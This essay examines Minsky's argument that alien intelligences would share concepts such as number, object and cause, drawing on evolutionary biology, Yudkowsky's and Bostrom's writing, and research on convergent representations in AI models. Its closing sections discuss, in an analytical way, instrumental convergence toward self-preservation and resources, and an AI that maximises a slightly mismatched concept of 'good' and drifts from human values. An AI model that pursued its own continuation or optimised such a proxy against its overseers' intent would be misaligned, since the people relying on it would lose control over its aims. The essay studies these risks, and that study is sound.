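Watumull and Chomsky described Minsky and Bobrow's search through small Turing machines and added that the counting it found "reduces to a form of Merge". Merge can produce a counting series from a single item, *a*. Merging *a* with itself gives {a}, since a set doesn't list the same member twice. Merging *a* with that gives {a, {a}}, and then {a, {a, {a}}}, a series that can stand for 1, 2, 3 and so on. They concluded that an evolutionary search would plausibly find something like Merge early, as Minsky's search had found arithmetic.

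The search found counting, which is only a special case of Merge. An A-machine adds one symbol to a string and never joins two structures it has already built, whereas Merge joins "the dog" to "chased the cat". Minsky proved that counting suffices for any computation, but making a counting machine imitate Merge takes further programming, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a search would find such a program early.

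Watumull and Chomsky also held that Merge arose from a simple rewiring of the brain, apparently in humans alone and quite recently. That history is in tension with the chapter's claim that Merge is so simple that evolution is bound to find it, since hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution would have produced it only once.

Linguists who share some of their optimism make more modest predictions. Universe Today reports that Jeffrey Watumull, at a symposium in Los Angeles, expected an alien language to have nouns, verbs and clauses. Jeffrey Punske and Bridget Samuels noted that some linguists doubt that even human languages all have nouns and verbs. Punske and Samuels expected only that aliens would combine small meaningful units into larger ones.

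Watumull and Chomsky were much less generous to neural networks, which they described as brute-force systems that "will never be genuinely intelligent". But neural networks now write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and their designers did not have to build in Merge. They are therefore intelligent by Minsky's test, the ability to solve hard problems.

### One case of intelligence

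To get from human thought to alien thought, Minsky also needed the premise that, since humans were the first on Earth to develop a large intelligence, "we probably did it in some likely way." He allowed that accidents settle the details of evolution, but expected the broad outline to follow whatever is simple and therefore probable.

A single case can't show that intelligent species usually arise by the same route. Suppose that nine in ten do, or that there are a thousand equally common routes. In either universe, the first intelligent species on a planet has taken exactly one route, and it can't tell from that alone which universe it lives in. The first species is more likely to have taken a quick route, but that route may be quick only for animals that start with the bodies and brains available on Earth.

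The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks that evolution provides more cases. He has collected examples of convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight. Octopuses and fish have eyes that are alike in detail, though biologists are almost certain that their common ancestor had no such eye. According to Universe Today, the laws of optics leave only one good design for a large animal that needs sharp sight. If thinking is as tightly constrained as seeing, Minsky's premise is sound. Watumull and Chomsky cite Conway Morris to support that premise.

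Conway Morris may have become less sure of part of this. According to Smithsonian Magazine, his 2003 book *Life's Solution* presented creatures functionally similar to humans as inevitable on other planets. In a later talk, he argued that animals are nowhere near human reasoning and would never reach it, which makes our kind of mind seem a less common outcome of evolution.

Charles Lineweaver's *Paleontological Tests: Human-like Intelligence Is Not a Convergent Feature of Evolution* (2007) argued that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence. Brain size relative to body size does rise along the line that leads to humans, but we chose that trait because we are extreme in it. Nose length would show a similar rise along the line that leads to elephants. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years and have not built radio telescopes.

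Lineweaver also questioned whether convergent lineages are independent. The animals that evolved eyes had shared a single lineage for about 3.5 billion years and had been separate for only about 500 million. They therefore inherited the same biochemistry and many of the same genetic switches. This inheritance, which aliens would not share, limited how the animals could evolve.

Human-like intelligence has appeared only once, but not necessarily because it is improbable. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) point out that a trait can also be unique because the first species to have it prevented others from evolving it, or because the other species that had it died out. Biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired the structures for photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once. Then they recognised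 that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done so separately, about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out early, nobody would know about this second case. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have driven other lineages with minds like ours to extinction.

Much of this dispute is about how often intelligence evolves, while Minsky's conclusion is about how similar intelligent species are. Rescher gave a habitable planet a one-in-a-million chance of producing intelligent, social beings, but still estimated that a hundred trillion planets have them. Even if intelligence is that rare, every intelligent species could still rely on objects and goals.

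Lineweaver's point about shared ancestry is more of a problem for Minsky, because it limits the evidence from other animals. The octopus is probably the best test. Its lineage split from ours more than 600 million years ago, and the common ancestor was presumably a tiny worm with little or no brain. The octopus brain has an entirely different layout from ours, yet Mills and colleagues note that octopuses use tools, which seems to require treating a thing as separate from its surroundings and knowing what it is good for. That suggests that two very different brains came to think in terms of objects. But both lineages inherited much of the same genetic machinery, and both live among rocks and shells, so the octopus is a poor guide to minds in Rescher's soupy sea.

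## What the argument implies about alien values and artificial minds

Minsky looked for what all intelligent minds would have in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), has long warned against generalising about minds in this way. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he pictured the space of possible minds as a sphere in which all of humanity is a tiny dot. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which share some cellular machinery.

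He argues partly from the number of possible minds. Even counting only those that a trillion bits can describe, there are about 2 to the trillionth power of them. Any one of these could disprove a claim about all of them, or prove a claim that at least one has some property.

Minsky's claim that "every intelligence must develop symbol-systems" for objects, causes and goals is the kind of generalisation Yudkowsky distrusts. But a claim about all minds can be true, however many there are, if there is a reason that applies to all of them. For example, no mind can find an even prime number greater than 2. Minsky's reason was that a learner with limited resources must be able to apply old experience to new situations. This applies to a great many minds, but not to those that never learn or that have unlimited memory.

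Otherwise the two positions are mostly compatible, because Yudkowsky was writing about which minds are possible and Minsky about which ones an evolutionary search is likely to reach. Minsky never denied that B-machines exist. A mind without numbers could likewise be possible but so hard to reach that no planet ever produces one.

Yudkowsky's *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008) takes its title from science-fiction aliens who look strange but think like modern English-speakers. He traced the mistake of imagining aliens this way to how we predict other people. A brain is too complicated to model piece by piece, so we imagine ourselves in the other person's place and see how we would react. That works among humans, who share the same basic emotions, but not for a mind with emotions we have never felt. An alien without a sense of humour might watch the Marx Brothers without understanding why people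 enjoy them.

Minsky mostly avoided this mistake, because he argued from limited resources and a search through machines. Yudkowsky's examples are also about emotions, humour and values, not arithmetic. Yudkowsky's criticism applies better to Minsky's remarks on grammar and the self, which started from human habits.

### Having goals and sharing them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The superintelligent will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Even *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay that argues against predictions of doom built on the thesis, accepts its basic form as "roughly correct".

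Minsky's essay is consistent with the thesis. The economics argument implies that aliens have goals and break them into subgoals, but not which goals they have. Minsky assumed that the aliens would be willing to cooperate, and he warned that we might be "unable to sympathize" with what very advanced ones cared about. His sentence "Sparseness means we can trust one another" concludes a discussion of whether two people mean the same thing by "green", so it is about trusting that words have shared meanings, not about trusting each other's intentions.

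Sparseness would be a poor argument for shared values, because Minsky expected it to fail for complicated things, and human values seem complicated. They include fairness, friendship, curiosity and a dislike of boredom, and each could vary in many ways. A simple aim such as staying alive is more likely to be shared.

The second thesis in Bostrom's paper, instrumental convergence, is closer to Minsky's reasoning. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as continued existence and more resources. Minsky similarly expected beings at an early stage of mental evolution to care about survival and about controlling the physical world. Shared means don't guarantee friendly relations, since two species that both find iron useful might trade it or fight over it.

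### Aliens who prize prime numbers

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes minds that share our arithmetic but not our values. His Pebblesorters care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader soon notices that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. A revered leader once made a heap of 91, and later generations scattered it (91 is 7 × 13). Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103 (1,957 is 19 × 103).

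Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used a similar parable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to LessWrong's *iabied misc discussion thread*, the parable is about intelligent aliens who care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests.

Suppose we met such nest-builders. A message in the style of Lincos could establish that 7 × 13 = 91, and both sides would understand it. After a few examples we could predict that they would keep a nest of 89 stones and reject one of 91. They would have the concept of an object, since they count stones. They would know that removing two stones from the nest of 91 makes it correct, and they could make that a subgoal. We could agree with them on every fact about the nest and still not care how many stones were in it. Greater intelligence wouldn't remove this difference in values, because it would only help them check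 larger nests.

Yudkowsky and Soares think aliens who love primes are unlikely. They write that most evolved species would not choose prime-numbered nests because "there are just a lot of other ways to be". They add that most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people.

One participant in the LessWrong thread objected that counting the alternatives isn't enough, because AI developers are aiming at a target, even if a narrow target is easier to miss. Most arrangements of steel would collapse, but that doesn't mean bridges will. Another participant pointed out that picking at random from all possible minds is a poor model of how anyone builds an AI.

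Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables. A parable is enough to show that minds with the same arithmetic can want different things, but how often they would depends on how minds come to exist, which a parable can't establish.

### Reasons to expect values to converge

Some people expect intelligent species to arrive at similar values. *Alien Axiology*, an essay on what aliens would value, argues this from evolution and game theory. It claims that species become more cooperative as they spread and grow more intelligent, and that any species that exploits weaker ones invites the same treatment from a stronger one. It concludes that the sensible policy is not to abuse power, because an infinite universe always contains a stronger species.

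This works only if the stronger species can find out how the weaker one behaved and cares enough to respond. It also gives aliens a reason to behave well but not to value anyone else's welfare, so the nest-builders could honour every treaty while caring only about stones.

A better argument starts from the origin of moral instincts. In a comment on the 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader cited research in evolutionary psychology that traces these instincts to life in large groups of mostly unrelated members who cooperate. A species that builds spaceships probably needs large-scale cooperation too, and might evolve similar instincts about cheating and fairness. The reader made an exception for intelligent creatures organised like ants, whose colonies are families.

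Another reader replied that moral instincts are separate from moral concepts. People are neither complete egoists nor complete altruists, yet they understand both ideas. Aliens could therefore fully understand altruism and have no inclination towards it.

Moral realists, who believe in moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, have another reason to expect agreement. If such truths exist, intelligent minds might discover them as they discover arithmetic. Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters reason this way about AI, assuming that a superintelligent machine would immediately see that a heap of 8 is incorrect. The machine would see that 8 isn't prime, but that alone would give it no reason to scatter the heap. To get from shared moral knowledge to shared values, a realist must also claim that knowing what is right makes a mind want to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is true even of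 humans.

### From evolved minds to built ones

Minsky was writing about aliens that evolved, and he mentioned machines only in passing. After explaining how people turn whole thoughts into parts of new ones, he added, "The same in our computers, too."

The economics argument applies to machines almost unchanged. Memory and computing time cost money, and extra hardware doesn't remove the need to group features into objects, because each added feature doubles the number of possible scenes.

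Sparseness is harder to apply to neural networks because it assumes a search that tries simple things first. Engineers train a network by giving random values to its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, then repeatedly changing them all slightly to reduce the network's errors. This procedure doesn't try programs in order of length, starting with the shortest, but there may still be a bias towards simplicity. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis found that networks with random values compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, much as random mutations tend to produce simple molecular structures.

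Built minds may differ more from evolved ones in what they want. Natural selection favours creatures that act to survive and reproduce, while a designer could in principle build a machine that is indifferent to both. Language models also learn from human writing, which no alien has done. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives this as a reason the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to them. It claims that models pick up human values along with human knowledge as they learn to imitate human arguments, so there is zero chance that they would settle on a plan wholly alien to common sense.

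Zero is too low an estimate, because human writing includes the speeches of fanatics and villains, and a model that can imitate those has learned to reproduce their values. Developers can also train a model further towards almost any aim. The default behaviour of one kind of AI can't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible agents. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect language models to start out closer to human values than a randomly chosen mind would.

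### Natural and convergent abstractions

AI researchers also ask whether different minds would share concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world's structure leads a wide variety of minds to the same high-level concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay by a critic, describes these concepts as fairly simple summaries that keep the information relevant for prediction.

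The standard example is a gas. A canister contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, to know how the gas will affect them. Almost nothing else about the molecules matters at that distance. If most of the world is like this, very different minds should find the same summaries useful.

Critics doubt that the world settles which things belong together. One reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* noted that a very dark red and a very dark green are close together when measured by their amounts of red, green and blue light, but far apart when measured by hue. Another reader answered that research on natural abstractions relies on information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another however they are described. This deals with the measurement problem, but not with Rescher's objection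 that different creatures want to predict different things.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted in May 2026, defends the weaker claim that minds reach the same concepts when they face similar pressures and learn in similar environments. The analogy is with convergent evolution in animals. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move quickly through water, but that shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies.

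The main pressure is the cost of computation. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ numbers, whereas treating it as an object often takes only a few, such as its position and momentum. How many concepts two minds share then depends on what else they have in common:

| What the minds share | Concepts they should both have |
|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causal structure |
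| Similar size and surroundings as well | Solid objects, liquids, containers, tools, obstacles, markets |
| Study of Earth, or training on human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

Minsky's concepts of number, object and cause are all in the first row. Rescher's jellyfish would have what is in that row, as we do, but might lack much of what is in the second.

The post's argument closely resembles Minsky's economics argument, but the post does not mention him. Neither do the three 2008 essays by Yudkowsky or *Alien Axiology*. As far as these texts show, the views in them arose independently of his. Watumull and Chomsky do cite Minsky, as does the blog post *Exploring LLMs Through Minsky's Lens on Universal Intelligence*, which applies his essay to language models.

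### What AI models have in common

Researchers can now check whether separately trained systems form similar concepts. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and gives similar inputs similar lists. Researchers cannot compare two networks' lists directly, but they can check whether "dog" is close to "wolf" and far from "jellyfish" in both networks.

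In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and two colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world behind their data. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Huh gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and only the pictures' captions to 11 language models. The more capable the models were, the more similar their representations were.

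Some of that similarity was an artefact of the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can score as similar by chance. Representing each input with a longer list of numbers raises the score on measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives two 30-layer models 900 chances of a high score.

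To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings between the two models' inputs, measured how much similarity remained, and counted only the similarity above that level. The trend in overall similarity largely disappeared, but the models still agreed on which items were nearest neighbours, though not on how close they were. So the models do converge, but less than the original results suggested.

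In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent number, the concept Minsky cared about most. They found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the models' representations of 0 to 999. The patterns appeared in every kind of model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

The shared pattern did not mean the models had learned the same thing. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on the same 10 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They tested whether a simple classifier could recover a number's last digit from the network's representation of that number. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer, the usual design for language models, scored 85, and a newer design called Gated DeltaNet scored 78. An older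 design, the LSTM, scored no better than chance, although its ten-number pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

When researchers replaced each number in the text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number was, the pattern remained but the classifier failed. The pattern therefore reflects how often people write particular numbers. A period of 10 presumably comes from our decimal notation, and texts by aliens who counted in eights might well produce a different one. These results are evidence that models absorb the habits of their data, which is different from finding arithmetic because it is simple.

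Another of their experiments is more encouraging for Minsky's argument. They trained models only on addition, with no ordinary text. When the numbers were long enough to span several tokens, the models had to work out remainders to get the right answer, and this pushed them to develop circular representations suited to that task.

In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues compared 630 AI models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. Better models resembled the brains more closely. The correlation between performance and resemblance was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models, but it fell to 0.54 and 0.31 after the researchers controlled for model size. The lower figures are safer to rely on because Gröger and colleagues found that scores on the similarity measure used in the study can be inflated for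 large models.

The main objection to all this evidence is that the models learn from data that people produced. *An Ontology of Representations* says they are converging on the world as "filtered through human instruments and theories", not on reality itself. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. He said much else doesn't translate so easily, which is why people visit an art museum instead of just reading the catalogue.

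Lineweaver's doubt about eyes applies here too, since cases that share an inheritance can look more independent than they are. A stronger test would use models trained on data that people neither wrote nor selected.

### Whether "good" is a shared concept

Even a concept that models seem to share with us may match ours only in ordinary cases. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* illustrates this with image classifiers. A standard classifier recognises an apple in a normal photograph, but someone can make it confidently label the same picture a toaster with changes that people barely notice.

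Work by Fort and colleagues suggests that the gap depends partly on how one builds the classifier. They gave it several versions of each image at different resolutions and required its answers to agree. The classifier became much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled it made sense to people. For instance, an attack meant to make it see an elephant as a dinosaur coloured the elephant green and added spikes. A machine trained on internet images could learn the human-like concept, but only with the right design.

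The post raises the same question about "good". Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, learned a fairly general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, very different minds should arrive at it. If it is only convergent, it may match ours in familiar situations but differ elsewhere, as the classifier's concept of an apple did. The post doesn't answer the question, though one commenter guessed that "good" as humans understand it is not a natural abstraction.

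If Minsky's aliens had our concept of good, that would mean only that they could understand us when we talked about it. Developers might be able to make an AI act on the concept as well as understand it. *Convergence of abstractions* describes a possible design in which an AI's model of the world contains an accurate representation of human values, and a simpler mechanism makes that representation the AI's goal. The page calls this "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence.

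The design would make small differences between the AI's concept of good and ours matter much more. If one adjusts an image until a standard classifier rates it as apple-like as possible, the result drifts away from what people would call an apple. An AI that worked hard enough to maximise its concept of good could drift away from ours in the same way.
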